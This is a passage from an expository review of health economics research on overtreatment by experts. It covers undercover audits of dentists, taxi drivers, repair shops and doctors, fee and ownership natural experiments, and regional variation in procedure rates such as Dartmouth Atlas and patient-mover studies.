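Patients can arrange a weaker form of separation themselves by asking another expert before agreeing to treatment. *Looking inside the lab*, a systematic review of economic experiments on health care, includes one by Mimra and colleagues in which overtreatment fell when patients could consult another physician.

The option of a second opinion probably works because physicians cannot tell which patients will use it, and the benefit may disappear if too few do. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Sülzle and Wambach in which the same market can settle into three patterns. In the worst, every expert exaggerates and no customer seeks a second opinion, because the next expert would exaggerate too. In the other two, some customers get a second opinion and experts exaggerate only some of the time. A second opinion protects a customer only if the second expert is reasonably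 honest, which the market does not guarantee.

Insurance gives customers less reason to check. *Looking inside the lab* also reports an experiment by Huck and colleagues in which all the patients shared the cost of each treatment. Patients then went to the physician more often, and physicians overtreated them more. Competition between physicians reduced that effect, whereas in the student market above, overtreatment rose with competition.

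### Undercover customers

The objection about students and pocket money does not apply to undercover visits, which involve real experts working for real fees. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study by Gottschalk and colleagues in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 50 of them (27.8%) recommended treatment.

The researchers counted all 50 recommendations as fraud. That goes too far, since some of the dentists may have misread an X-ray or sincerely believed in early treatment. But dentists recommended treatment for the same teeth significantly more often when the patient appeared less well off than when the patient appeared well off. Honest error about a tooth should not depend on the patient's social standing, so error cannot be the whole explanation.

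Schneider (2012) took cars to garages undercover and found that more than half of the repairs the mechanics carried out were unnecessary. This rate is higher than the Swiss one for dentists, but it counts repairs rather than visits, so the comparison doesn't show that mechanics are twice as dishonest as dentists. The rate also doesn't show how much of the unnecessary work was due to greed and how much to poor diagnosis.

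Taxi rides allow a cleaner test, because the passenger's need is the shortest route. Balafoutas and colleagues sent assistants on 348 rides in Athens. About 45% of the drivers took at least a short detour, and 11% overcharged. Detours were about twice as long for passengers who said they did not know the city as for those who gave only the destination, in Greek. Honest navigation errors would not explain this difference, because they would affect both groups equally. Drivers were also more likely to overcharge passengers who spoke English and so seemed unlikely to know the tariff.

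In a second round of rides, some passengers mentioned that their employer would reimburse the fare, and overcharging rose from 20% to 37%. Kerschbamer and colleagues found a similar response among computer repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about 70 euros, but more than 80% higher when the customer said that an insurer would pay. The shops replaced more parts than necessary and billed for more hours than they had worked. In a survey, repair shops attributed the higher bills mainly to insured customers caring less about the cost.

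A later study of German computer shops tested whether customers could protect themselves by looking up the fault online. Customers who suggested the right fault paid about the same as those who suggested nothing, but customers who suggested the wrong one paid twice as much. Some of the extra charge may come from technicians doing what the customer asked, which is overtreatment without any inducement.

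A financial adviser who sells another company's policies is often separate from the provider in name only, because he earns a commission on the sale. In an undercover study of life insurance agents in India by Anagol and colleagues, as few as 5% of recommendations suited the customer, and agents commonly recommended whichever product paid the higher commission.

### When the patient buys the medicine elsewhere

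The taxi and computer studies varied what the customer knew or who would pay. To test the effect of the expert's own gain directly, researchers have to remove that gain and change nothing else. They could do this in China because doctors there often earned money from the drugs they prescribed. *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* (2020) reports that private clinics usually charge nothing for a consultation and earn most of their income from drug sales. It also cites earlier research in which Chinese physicians prescribed medicines, especially antibiotics, when they should not have.

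Doctors might answer that patients expect antibiotics and leave unhappy without them. In *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse*, Currie, Lin and Zhang (2010) examined the patient's side by sending two actors with identical flu-like complaints to the same physician. One described only the symptoms. The other also asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate, and received fewer antibiotics and a cheaper prescription.

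Currie, Lin and Meng (2014) then removed the doctor's financial gain in *Addressing Antibiotic Abuse in China*. Some of their undercover patients told the doctor that they would buy the medicine somewhere else, so he could still prescribe anything he liked but would not earn from it. These patients had the same complaint as the others and needed the same treatment, but doctors prescribed them fewer antibiotics. Lu (2014), summarising a 2012 version of the work, notes that removing the financial incentive had a stronger effect than increasing the patient's knowledge. Currie and her co-authors concluded that the overuse came mostly from doctors, not from patients who demanded the drugs.

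This is the clearest evidence in the section that revenue causes needless treatment. It rules out habit and ignorance as explanations, because a doctor who prescribed antibiotics for every cold for those reasons would do so wherever the patient bought them. It also approximates the effect of a policy that separates prescribing from selling, since every patient must buy elsewhere in a country that forbids doctors to sell drugs.

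The request might still have influenced doctors for reasons other than their own earnings. A doctor might think that a patient who plans to shop around is short of money, or might expect a pharmacist to question the prescription. Either could make the doctor more restrained.

Lu's own experiment varied the doctor's gain and the patient's insurance together. Testers asked for a prescription on behalf of an absent relative with diabetes or high blood pressure. They said at random whether the relative was insured and whether they would buy the drugs at the doctor's hospital. Insured patients who planned to buy at the hospital received more expensive prescriptions on average. This interaction suggests that doctors held back somewhat when the patient would have to pay.

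Lagarde and Blaauw (2022), in *Overtreatment and benevolent provider moral hazard*, studied South African doctors who charge a flat fee that covers both the consultation and the medicine. These doctors are integrated agents with the opposite incentive to those in the Chinese test, because every pill they hand over reduces their profit. The researchers trained 12 actors to present a mild viral bronchitis, which clears up without medicine. Two actors visited each of 113 doctors a week apart, and one of the two, chosen at random, asked for a written prescription to take to a pharmacy. After that request, the doctor neither gained nor lost money from the drugs, as under full separation.

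Separation did not reduce overtreatment. Doctors recommended unnecessary drugs to nearly everyone in both situations, and the request did not change how often they chose antibiotics. When the patient would buy the drugs elsewhere, the drugs were worth 37% more and the patient's total expenses were 17% higher. Doctors had picked generics, cheaper manufacturers and bulk packaging when spending their own money, but stopped doing so when the money was not theirs.

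Lagarde and Blaauw allow for other explanations. A patient who asks for a pharmacy prescription may seem to want better drugs, although the actors also said they hoped to pay less. Pharmacies may also stock fewer of the cheapest products. Even so, the result eases the doubt about the Chinese study, because if a request to buy elsewhere were enough to make doctors choose cheaper drugs, the South African prescriptions should have become cheaper.

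The results from the two countries suggest that the effect of separation depends on what it replaces. It removes a profit on drugs in one country and a reason to economise in the other. The South African doctors overprescribed even when it cost them money, so revenue from drugs cannot have been their motive. They may have acted out of habit, or out of caution, since a cough can also mean pneumonia or asthma. A doctor may also prescribe medicine to satisfy patients and keep them coming back, which would be a different financial motive.

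The South African doctors had agreed to take part and knew that actors would visit. If knowing this made them more careful, their usual prescribing is worse than the results show. The actors' complaint was also deliberately easy, so that any competent doctor could reach the right answer. Undercover studies depend on such cases because an actor can describe a cough but cannot fake a torn tendon on a scan or have an operation for the sake of a study. The findings are therefore strongest for prescriptions and routine repairs, and weakest for surgery.

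A single undercover visit also doesn't show what happens afterward. A good doctor who is unsure may advise the patient to wait a week and come back, but the actor never returns. The researcher can't see whether a real patient would have gone through with a dubious recommendation either. To learn that, economists have to follow real patients over time and see what happens when financial incentives change.

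## What happens when doctors' pay or ownership changes

Economists who study real patients look for events, called natural experiments, that change how much doctors gain from treating patients but leave patients' need for treatment roughly the same. For example, a public insurer might change its fees, or a practice might buy its own scanner. If doctors then treat similar patients differently, the change in their gain is the likely reason. The weakness of this method is that the patients may not really be similar.

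### The trouble with counting surgeons

Early studies that compared regions, including Fuchs (1978), found more surgery in areas with more surgeons per head. This could mean that surgeons with too few patients talk people into operations, or that surgeons settle where demand is already high. Regional differences in surgery also have several other possible causes.

Dranove and Wehner (1994) showed the problem by applying the same method to childbirth. The method implied that having more obstetricians in an area causes more births. Obstetricians have a lot of influence over how a woman delivers but almost none over whether she gets pregnant, so the method was clearly measuring something other than persuasion. According to *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2013), economists then replaced it with studies of income changes that doctors had not caused themselves.

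Dranove objected to the method and does not deny that doctors sometimes induce demand. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain*, Dranove and Garthwaite (2024) write that a doctor who alone decides how to treat back pain may recommend unwarranted but profitable surgery. They doubt that AI advice would prevent this if the doctor could ignore it, though accurate advice could make insurers more confident in challenging the doctor.

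### Fewer births and different fees

Gruber and Owings (1996) studied how obstetricians responded when US fertility fell during the 1970s, which left them with fewer deliveries to charge for. They could recover some of the lost income by performing more caesareans, which usually pay better than vaginal births. A mother's need for the operation shouldn't depend on how many other women are having babies. In Johnson and Rehavi's summary of the study, a 5% fall in obstetricians' income raised the caesarean rate by 1 percentage point.

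That is one extra operation per hundred births. The US caesarean rate rose from about one in five births in 1996 to nearly one in three in 2010, so an effect of this size could explain only a small part of such a rise. The pattern also did not recur when fertility fell again between 1989 and 1996, as the caesarean rate fell too. Managed care was spreading at the time and removed much of the financial gain from operating, which may have hidden the effect.

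Fee changes are harder to interpret because they affect doctors in two opposing ways. If the fee for an operation falls, doctors earn less from each one, so they have less reason to perform it. But their total income falls too, and they may operate more to make up the loss. NBER's *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births* describes an argument by Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin that the first effect should be stronger when Medicaid fees fall. Some doctors depend heavily on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, so a cut in its fees greatly reduces their income. Patients on Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, make up a smaller part of most practices, so a cut in Medicaid fees should lead doctors to do less of whatever has become less profitable.

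Gruber and his co-authors estimated that paying doctors an extra $100 for a caesarean, relative to a vaginal birth, raised the caesarean rate by 0.7 percentage points. Grant (2009), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, repeated the analysis with the same data and found a much weaker effect. Other trends in the same years explained much of the original result, and the first team had accidentally left out several births. Grant estimated that an extra $1,000 raises the rate by about 1 point. Johnson and Rehavi cite figures showing that Medicare paid doctors only about $370 more for a caesarean. By Grant's estimate, removing a gap of that size would lower the rate by less than half a point.

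Fees seem to matter more for other kinds of care. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, studied Medicare's 1997 merger of payment regions. Medicare pays doctors more in some regions than in others, so the merger raised pay in some areas and cut it in others, for reasons unrelated to patients' health. On average, a 2% increase in pay led to 3% more care, so Medicare's spending on that care rose by about 5%. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded much more strongly than less discretionary care.

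This is the opposite of what the lost-income argument predicts for Medicare, but it doesn't show how much of the extra care was overtreatment. A cataract operation that a surgeon adds because the fee went up may still restore the patient's sight. Clemens and Gottlieb found only small effects on health, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out larger ones.

### Doctors who buy scanners

In a 2012 draft, Clemens and Gottlieb also reported that doctors outside radiology bought MRI scanners when the price of a scan rose. A doctor who owns a scanner earns money from tests he used to refer elsewhere. In *Acquisition of MRI equipment by doctors drives up imaging use and spending*, Baker (2010) studied what happened when orthopaedists and neurologists acquired scanners. Baker used a random 20% of the Medicare claims that these specialists submitted from 1999 to 2005 (Deshchenko 2010, *Imaging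 use and spending climb when docs own MRIs*).

After orthopaedists began billing for MRI, the number of scans within 30 days of a patient's first visit rose by about 38%. Spending on these patients' other care also rose.

According to HealthExec's report on the *Health Affairs* article, orthopaedists who later bought scanners were already ordering about 20 more scans per 1,000 episodes of care than colleagues who never bought one. A simple comparison of owners with non-owners would therefore exaggerate the effect of ownership. But the two groups' rates had been moving in parallel before the purchase, and in the first quarter after it the gap jumped to about 45 scans. For neurologists, the gap grew by about 60, to nearly 140. The higher rates persisted, so the increase was not just brief enthusiasm for a new machine.

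The timing makes a change in the patients an unlikely explanation. But it doesn't prove that the doctors ordered scans for the money, because a scanner down the hall is also more convenient, and some patients may have had a useful scan that they would otherwise have skipped. Scientific American's *Patients Get More Unnecessary Scans from Doctors Who Own Equipment* reports that patients sent for scans by doctors who profited from the equipment were about 50 years old on average, compared with about 57 for other doctors' patients. The problems that the scans found were about equally severe in both groups. Paxton, one of the researchers, suggested that the owners had a lower threshold for ordering a scan.

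An unnecessary scan can also lead to unnecessary treatment. Health Imaging's *Study: In-office MRI leads to more back surgeries* reports that Shreibati and Baker linked doctors' purchases of scanners to more surgery for low back pain. They call this a treatment cascade, in which a scan leads to low-value procedures that doctors would not otherwise have performed.

### When the patient is a doctor

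Researchers can also compare patients who differ in how well they can judge the advice. If doctors recommend needless operations, patients who are doctors themselves should accept fewer of them. Johnson and Rehavi describe a survey by Domenighetti and colleagues (1993) in the Swiss canton of Ticino. Doctors reported having had one of seven major operations about a third less often than other people. This fits with ordinary patients being overtreated, but doctors may also be healthier or more willing to put up with a minor complaint.

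Johnson and Rehavi could adjust for such differences much better because they matched birth records with medical licences. They identified 3,296 doctors who had their first baby in California between 1996 and 2005. They compared these births with about 580,000 other first births in families where at least one parent had a college degree. After adjusting for age, health risks and other characteristics, they found that the doctors had 7% fewer caesareans.

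The entire difference came from caesareans that obstetricians decided on during labour, when a mother without medical training is least able to check the advice because she has no time to research it or get a second opinion. Mothers who were doctors had 11% fewer of these operations than other mothers, and 9% fewer than other mothers in the same hospital. In Texas, the overall gap was 8%, and records from later years show that most of it remained when the researchers compared patients of the same obstetrician. The gap was therefore not mainly due to doctors choosing better hospitals or more patient obstetricians.

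A second comparison tested whether money was involved. About 15% of California births took place in hospitals that belonged to a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that in this case ran the hospitals and paid its doctors a salary, so neither the obstetrician nor the hospital gained from a caesarean. Mothers who were not doctors had caesarean rates about 5 percentage points lower in these hospitals than elsewhere, while mothers who were doctors had the same adjusted rate in both. The financial incentive apparently affected only patients who could not easily judge the advice.

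This pattern also makes some other explanations less likely. Fear of lawsuits would explain it only if obstetricians expected fewer lawsuits from doctors in most hospitals but more from doctors who give birth in the HMO's hospitals. Lawyers and self-employed women did not have lower caesarean rates than other educated mothers, which suggests that doctors don't avoid caesareans because time off work costs them a lot.

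Outside the HMO's hospitals, mothers who were doctors had fewer serious tears and infections than other mothers, and their babies had fewer injuries, so the caesareans they avoided were probably unnecessary. Inside the HMO's hospitals, mothers who were not doctors had more serious tears and haemorrhages than similar mothers elsewhere. Removing the profit from caesareans may therefore have prevented some useful ones, much as capitation led the students in the laboratory to undertreat.

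One result from Texas fits less well, because doctors' wives had about as many caesareans as other mothers. Perhaps the husbands knew little about current obstetrics or were not in the room for the whole birth. Records also lacked the father's occupation in 15% of cases, which could hide a small effect. Obstetricians may also take more trouble over a fellow doctor out of professional courtesy, but not over a doctor's wife. Johnson and Rehavi cannot rule this out, but it would still mean that ordinary patients have operations that a little more patience would have avoided.

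Johnson thinks obstetricians are probably unaware that money influences their decisions (WRVO, 2013). If so, they are not inducing demand in the strict sense she later set out, because they believe in the operations they recommend. The needless caesareans would be a habit that revenue helped to form. That makes the two causes harder to separate, and appeals to obstetricians' honesty would do little to change the habit.

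### Cardiologists who diagnose and treat

In these studies, the same doctors usually both diagnosed and treated, and only their incentives or patients varied. *Tradeoffs from Integrating Diagnosis and Treatment in Markets for Health Care* (Afendulis and Kessler, 2006) compared doctors who both diagnose and treat with doctors who only diagnose, or at least do not operate.

Their patients had coronary artery disease, in which the arteries that supply the heart become blocked. A cardiologist finds the blockages by threading a thin tube into the arteries and taking images, a test called catheterisation. The patient then receives drugs, angioplasty or bypass surgery. In angioplasty, the doctor opens the artery with a small balloon on the end of a similar tube. In bypass surgery, a surgeon attaches a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around the blockage.

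Interventional cardiologists perform both the test and angioplasty. Other cardiologists perform the test and prescribe drugs, but refer patients elsewhere for angioplasty. Neither kind performs bypass surgery, so an interventional cardiologist gains from recommending angioplasty over drugs or surgery.

Afendulis and Kessler used Medicare records on about 106,000 patients who had the test in 1998. Sicker patients might seek out interventional cardiologists, so the study compared areas rather than individual patients. In areas with many interventional cardiologists, these doctors performed the test on 87% of patients, compared with 66% elsewhere. Patients in the two kinds of area had been about equally ill beforehand, judging by their hospital spending in the previous year, which differed by only $62.

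Diagnosis by an interventional cardiologist raised spending over the next year by $2,847, or about 10%, after adjustment for differences among patients, doctors and hospitals. It had no clear effect on deaths or on returns to hospital with heart trouble. The spending estimate depends heavily on the adjustments, so readers have to trust the statistical model. Unadjusted spending was $578 lower in the areas with more interventional cardiologists, which Afendulis and Kessler take to mean that any remaining bias would make their estimate too low.

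Interventional cardiologists' patients had more angioplasties, as the incentive would predict:

| Treatment | Diagnosis by an interventional cardiologist | Diagnosis by another cardiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Angioplasty | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Bypass surgery | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Drugs and other non-surgical care | 47.9% | 53.4% |

But the extra angioplasties did not raise the total bill. Patients who had angioplasty cost about $30,000 each over the following year, compared with $49,000 for bypass patients and $19,000 for those treated without surgery. Moving patients from drugs to angioplasty cost money, but moving others from bypass surgery to angioplasty saved more. The next table divides the total effect into these shifts and the differences among patients who had the same treatment. Each figure is a contribution to the average over all patients.

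| Source of the difference | Spending | Deaths within a year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Angioplasty instead of bypass surgery | −$1,024 | −0.06 |
| Angioplasty instead of non-surgical care | +$535 | −0.04 |
| Differences among angioplasty patients | +$1,179 | −0.06 |
| Differences among bypass patients | +$1,744 | −1.20 |
| Differences among non-surgical patients | +$414 | +0.89 |
| Total | +$2,847 | −0.46 |

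The shift toward angioplasty saved about $500 per patient on balance and slightly increased later heart attacks. Bills were still higher overall because more was spent on patients who had the same treatment, especially bypass surgery. Those bypass patients were also much less likely to die. About a quarter of patients had a bypass, so a 1.2 percentage point drop in the overall death rate means a drop of about 5 points among them. Among non-surgical patients, the death rate was about 1.7 points higher after diagnosis by an interventional cardiologist, though the evidence is weaker and the increase could be due to chance.

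Afendulis and Kessler suggest that interventional cardiologists are better at choosing patients for bypass surgery or matching them with surgeons, but may lack the skill or incentive to look after patients who don't have surgery. A simpler explanation could account for part of both results. If interventional cardiologists send healthier patients to surgery and keep frailer ones on drugs, deaths will fall in the first group and rise in the second, even if nobody gets better or worse care. The two differences largely cancel out overall, as they would if this explanation were right.

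Afendulis and Kessler say it would be completely impractical to ban doctors from both diagnosing and treating, because every doctor does both. They point to an inconsistency in the rules, which NBER's *Cost Effects of Integrating Diagnosis and Treatment* (2007) also emphasises. A surgeon may not pay a cardiologist for sending him a patient, but a cardiologist who recommends an angioplasty and performs it herself keeps the profit, which can influence her in the same way. Laws against self-referral restrict some similar arrangements but not this one.

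They propose paying interventional cardiologists more for diagnosis and less for treatment, if further research confirms their results. Baker's findings suggest this is risky, because doctors order a test more often when they earn more from it. They also propose letting doctors pay each other for some referrals, so that an interventional cardiologist could profit from sending a non-surgical patient to a colleague who would provide better care.

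### When the specialist is a colleague

An organisation can also both recommend an intervention and perform it. *Owning the Agent* (Lin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) reports that nearly half of US doctors now work for hospitals. One doctor at a hospital may diagnose a patient and another may operate, while the hospital collects both fees.

Heebsh (2020), in *Vertical Integration and Treatment Choices*, studied cardiologists who work in the same practice as heart surgeons. These cardiologists don't perform bypass surgery, but they may share in the practice's profits or feel pressure to keep patients in-house. Heebsh used about 676,000 Medicare catheterisations from 2008 to 2012. A 2010 Medicare fee update made joining a hospital more attractive to some cardiologists than to others, depending on the procedures they performed. Heebsh used this difference to predict which cardiologists would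 end up in a practice with a surgeon.

Patients of these integrated cardiologists were 7.7% more likely to have bypass surgery. Because only 8.3% of all patients had a bypass, this amounts to about 6 extra operations per 1,000 patients. Medical spending over the following 180 days was also 7.8% higher.

These patients' risk of death within 180 days was also 18.7% higher by Heebsh's main method. The extra operations could explain less than a twentieth of the increase, which was clearest among patients who had no surgery. Those patients also had fewer follow-up visits, so their doctors may have given them less attention. Afendulis and Kessler found higher mortality in the same group, which makes it more plausible that non-surgical patients received worse care.

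But when Heebsh compared the same cardiologists before and after they joined a surgeon's practice, the increase in deaths almost disappeared, while the increase in bypass surgery remained. The fee update also cut what cardiologists earned in their own offices, and lost income can change how doctors treat patients even if they don't change employers. The finding on surgery is therefore much better supported than the finding on deaths.

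Integration can encourage self-interested referrals and still save money, as it did for joint surgery in Massachusetts. In *Intermediation and Vertical Integration in the Market for Surgeons*, Brot-Goldberg and de Vaan (2019) studied which orthopaedists primary care doctors send patients to. Nearly two-thirds of referrals stayed within the same health system. They estimate that these internal referrals would fall by more than half without the part of doctors' preference for colleagues that efficiency doesn't explain, but that breaking up the systems would raise expected costs by 5%.

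Keeping patients within a health system saved money overall in Massachusetts, for two reasons. First, patients cost nearly 6% less over a year if the referring doctor and the orthopaedist belonged to the same system, probably because the two coordinated their work. Second, primary care doctors paid almost no attention to cost when they chose an orthopaedist, although some were far more expensive than others. A cheap system that keeps its patients therefore saves money, even if it does so for selfish reasons, because its doctors might otherwise send them somewhere more expensive. An expensive system that keeps its patients wastes money, but these losses were smaller than the savings.

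The 5% figure comes from a simulation that assumes orthopaedists' own costs would stay the same after a break-up. It measures spending rather than health, and it concerns who treats the patient more than whether the patient needs treatment. It is therefore weak evidence that separation would fail to prevent needless surgery, though it better supports the claim that separation can be expensive if the diagnosing doctor has no reason to care about the cost of the treatment that follows.

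Insurers in Massachusetts tried to give doctors such a reason through contracts that make them bear part of the cost of their referrals. Doctors with these contracts chose orthopaedists who were 3–6% less expensive. Brot-Goldberg and de Vaan calculate that the incentive would have to be 42% stronger to make up for what would be lost in a break-up. Stronger incentives would also expose doctors to heavy losses when a few patients turned out to be very ill, which a large integrated system can absorb more easily than a small independent practice.

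## Why procedure rates differ between regions

Changing doctors' pay usually has a fairly modest effect on how much they treat, but the amount of treatment can differ greatly between places. *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, 2016) reports that Medicare spent $14,423 on its average patient in Miami in 2010 and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Medicare's fees don't vary nearly enough between cities to explain this. Such gaps might arise because doctors in high-spending places treat too much, as researchers have often inferred, or because patients there are sicker, want more care or have better surgeons.

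### How small-area analysis works

Researchers usually compare places using small-area analysis. They group towns by the hospital that most of their residents use, then count operations by where the patient lives rather than where the surgeon operated. Otherwise, a town with a famous heart clinic would seem to have a very high rate of heart surgery even if most of the patients came from elsewhere. Researchers then divide each count by the number of residents to get a rate.

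The next step is to adjust for age. Suppose that surgeons in a state remove the tonsils of 20 in every 1,000 younger children each year and 5 in every 1,000 older ones. At those rates, a town with 1,000 of each would have 25 operations a year. If it has 50, its adjusted rate is twice the state average. A second town, with 500 younger and 2,000 older children, would have 20 operations. If it has 10, its adjusted rate is half the average. The first town's crude rate is about six times the second's, but its adjusted rate is only four times as high, because the first town has a larger share of younger children.

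School doctors in London made a similar calculation a century ago. The London County Council (1925) reported a steep rise in the number of children its doctors referred for treatment of enlarged tonsils and adenoids. The schools had 17,000 more new entrants that year, and the youngest children had the most tonsil trouble, but the larger intake explained only a quarter of the increase.

Small towns can also differ by chance. Researchers most often allow for this with a statistic called the systematic component of variation, according to *Regional and gender variations in appendicectomy*. For each area, they take the proportional gap between actual and expected operations, square it, and subtract what chance alone would produce, which is 1 divided by the expected number. They then average the results. An area with 130 operations where they expected 100 contributes 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, which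 suggests a real difference. An area with 13 operations where they expected 10 contributes 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, so chance could easily explain the gap.

Adjusting for illness is harder. Researchers usually learn what illnesses patients have from their doctors' bills, and doctors who order more tests find more illness. Finkelstein and colleagues point out that doctors in high-spending areas are therefore more likely to record a given condition. Patients there look sicker than they are, so a standard adjustment wrongly attributes some of their extra treatment to illness.

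### From English schools to the Dartmouth Atlas

Tonsillectomy, the removal of the tonsils, was the first operation that researchers studied in this way. Glover compared its rates among English schoolchildren in 1938, and *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* (Goodman and Goodman, 2017) describes this as the first study of variation in medical practice. *Tonsillectomy and circumcision* cites Glover's figures showing that the number of children in English public elementary schools who had the operation doubled from 42,000 in 1919 to 84,000 in 1937.

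In a report covering 1932, the Medical Officer of Health for Acton, in west London, wrote that figures from neighbouring areas varied most widely in how many children were judged to need a tonsillectomy. The officer blamed the "personal factor" among the doctors who inspected the children, and doubted that everyone would accept a common standard. These doctors worked for local authorities and probably earned nothing from the operations they recommended. If so, the rates varied widely even though diagnosis was already separate from treatment.

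In the United States, Wennberg began a similar study while planning health services for Vermont, where he expected to find towns with too little care. *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (Wennberg and Gittelsohn, 1973) instead reported wide differences between neighbouring communities in spending, hospital resources and use of services. Wennberg and Gittelsohn concluded that doctors were uncertain about how well many services worked. Kent Stater's guest column, *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*, reports that children in Morrisville were more than ten times as likely to have their tonsils removed as children in Middlebury. Vermont's population was fairly uniform, so a tenfold difference in need was unlikely. *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* (Bronner and Goodman, 2022) reports that people did not live longer in areas that spent more.

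Wennberg's group at Dartmouth later used Medicare records to extend the method to the whole country. Their Dartmouth Atlas, first published in 1996, divides the United States into 3,436 hospital service areas and groups these into 306 larger regions, each with at least one hospital that performs major heart surgery and neurosurgery. The table shows some of the gaps between areas with high and low rates, including figures for Maine from Dartmouth Medicine and recent English figures from *Tonsillectomy*, a critical review of the operation.

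| Measure | High area | Low area | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonsillectomy rate in Vermont | Morrisville | Middlebury | More than 10 |
| Tonsillectomy rate in England, about 2020 | Highest local authority area | Lowest local authority area | 7 |
| Yearly cost of tonsillectomies per resident in Maine, 1970s | $4.55 | $0.85 | 5.4 |
| Medicare spending per patient, 2010 | $14,423 (Miami) | $7,819 (Minneapolis) | 1.8 |
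| Medicare spending per patient, 2010 | $13,648 (McAllen, Texas) | $8,714 (El Paso, Texas) | 1.6 |

Total spending varies less than the rate of a single operation because spending covers many kinds of care, and a region that does a lot of one may do little of another. The Medicare regions are also much larger than Vermont towns, so differences within them partly cancel out.

### Where doctors have to use judgement

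Rates differ little between regions when doctors agree on who needs an operation. Nearly everyone who breaks a hip is diagnosed and has surgery, so the rate of surgery closely follows the rate of fractures. Goodman and Goodman report that hip fracture surgery varied little across Israeli regions, while most other procedures varied a lot.

Procedure rates differ between regions because surgeons disagree about patients with a middling chance of benefit. Suppose one surgeon operates when she thinks the chance of benefit is above 40%, and another when he thinks it is above 70%. They agree about patients with a 95% or a 5% chance, but disagree about those between 40% and 70%, so the gap in their rates depends on how many such patients they see. Almost no patients with broken hips fall in that range, so rates of surgery for them differ little.

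Wennberg's group found a disagreement of this kind when it worked with doctors in Maine on operations for an enlarged prostate. Some doctors believed in operating early to prevent worse trouble later, while others operated to relieve symptoms and saw no need to hurry if the patient could live with them. Most patients followed whatever advice they got. Studies in the late 1980s showed that surgery made urination easier but caused incontinence and sexual problems much more often than doctors had realised. On average, patients who understood this trade-off wanted less surgery than surgeons were performing. Surgeons who believed in operating early had therefore overtreated some patients, but had not induced demand in the strict sense, because they thought the operation was best for those patients.

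Doctors' decisions about their own children also suggest sincere disagreement. Dartmouth Medicine quotes a finding that the children of Californian paediatricians had fewer tonsillectomies than the children of other doctors. The other doctors had no obvious reason to put their own children through an operation they thought useless. They may have trusted a surgeon's advice, but they were better able than most parents to question it.

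The number of hospital beds can influence doctors' judgement too. Roemer's law, named after the health researcher Milton Roemer, holds that if patients have insurance, hospitals will fill whatever beds they build. Goodman and Goodman give the example of a patient whose heart failure is getting worse. Her doctor can admit her to hospital or treat her more intensively at home, and competent doctors often disagree about which is better. Doctors admit such patients more readily where beds are plentiful, probably without noticing that the supply affects their decision.

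Bronner and Goodman describe a comparison of Boston and New Haven, two cities with excellent teaching hospitals. Doctors in Boston used twice as many resources on their patients, and most of the extra beds went to patients whom doctors could reasonably have treated elsewhere. Death rates in the two cities were almost the same. Goodman and Goodman say that in many countries hospitals and doctors tend to gather in wealthier and more attractive places, though bed supply might also follow need if planners build hospitals where people are ill.

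Low variation within a country doesn't prove that its doctors have found the right rate, because they can agree with one another and still treat far too much or too little. Hysterectomy also varied little within Israel, but Israeli surgeons performed 122 per 100,000 women, compared with 394 in Canada.

### Following patients and doctors who move

To find out how much of the variation comes from patients, Finkelstein and colleagues followed people on Medicare who moved between regions from 1998 to 2008. A patient who moves from Miami to Minneapolis keeps her illnesses and preferences but gets new doctors and hospitals. Her use of care should stay the same if Miami spends more only because its residents are sicker, and drop at once to the Minneapolis level if the difference comes entirely from the place.

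When patients moved to low-spending regions, their use of care fell by about half the gap between the two regions in the year of the move, and patients who moved to high-spending regions increased their use by a similar proportion. There was no gradual change before or after the move. By the main estimate, differences between patients account for 47% of the gap between regions with above-average and below-average use, and differences between places account for the other 53%. If the dollar figures for Miami and Minneapolis reflected only the amount of care, a typical Miami patient who moved to Minneapolis would go from about $14,400 a year to about $10,400, compared with an average of $7,800 among her new neighbours.

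Patients' share of the gap ranged from 9% to 71% across types of care. It was large for emergency visits and preventive care, which patients often seek out themselves, and smaller for scans, other tests and hospital stays, which doctors mostly decide on. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the method works.

Attributing the whole gap to doctors overstates their influence by about a factor of two. The 53% covers everything about a place, including habits that patients pick up from their neighbours. Some of it may reflect better equipment or more skilled staff, so it is not a measure of overtreatment.

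Molitor (2018), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, separated the influence of doctors from that of their surroundings by following cardiologists who moved. The 2016 draft covers 19,945 cardiologists, 3,089 of whom moved to another region between 1998 and 2012. Molitor measured how often they treated heart attacks aggressively, with a catheter test within two days, instead of starting with drugs and waiting. On average, 43% of patients had the early test, and the rates in the middle half of regions spanned 10 percentage points.

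When cardiologists moved to a region with a procedure rate 10 percentage points higher, their own rate rose by 6 to 8 points within a year and then stayed there. By this estimate, surroundings explain 60–80% of the regional differences in how cardiologists treat heart attacks, and the doctors' own training and preferences explain the rest. The 2016 draft put the share explained by surroundings at two-thirds. Doctors late in their careers adapted about as much as younger ones.

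A newer study suggests that cardiologists are unusual in this respect. Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, used Medicare records from 1998 to 2013 to follow patients, and doctors of all specialties, who moved. When doctors moved, the amount of care they provided per patient shifted only about 40% of the way from their old region's level to their new region's. Badinski and colleagues attribute at least a third of the difference between high-use and low-use regions to doctors, less than 15% to doctors' surroundings and about half to patients.

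About two-fifths of the doctors' part of the gap between regions arises because some regions have more specialists. The rest, about 20% of the total gap, arises because doctors in the same specialty treat similar patients differently. But in cardiology, Badinski and colleagues agree with Molitor that doctors' own styles matter little. They suggest access to equipment such as catheter laboratories could be the reason. Molitor's evidence weighs against this, because 89% of the heart attack patients were in hospitals that had such a laboratory, and excluding the others hardly changed the results. The expectations of a doctor's colleagues may be a better explanation.

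### What doctors believe

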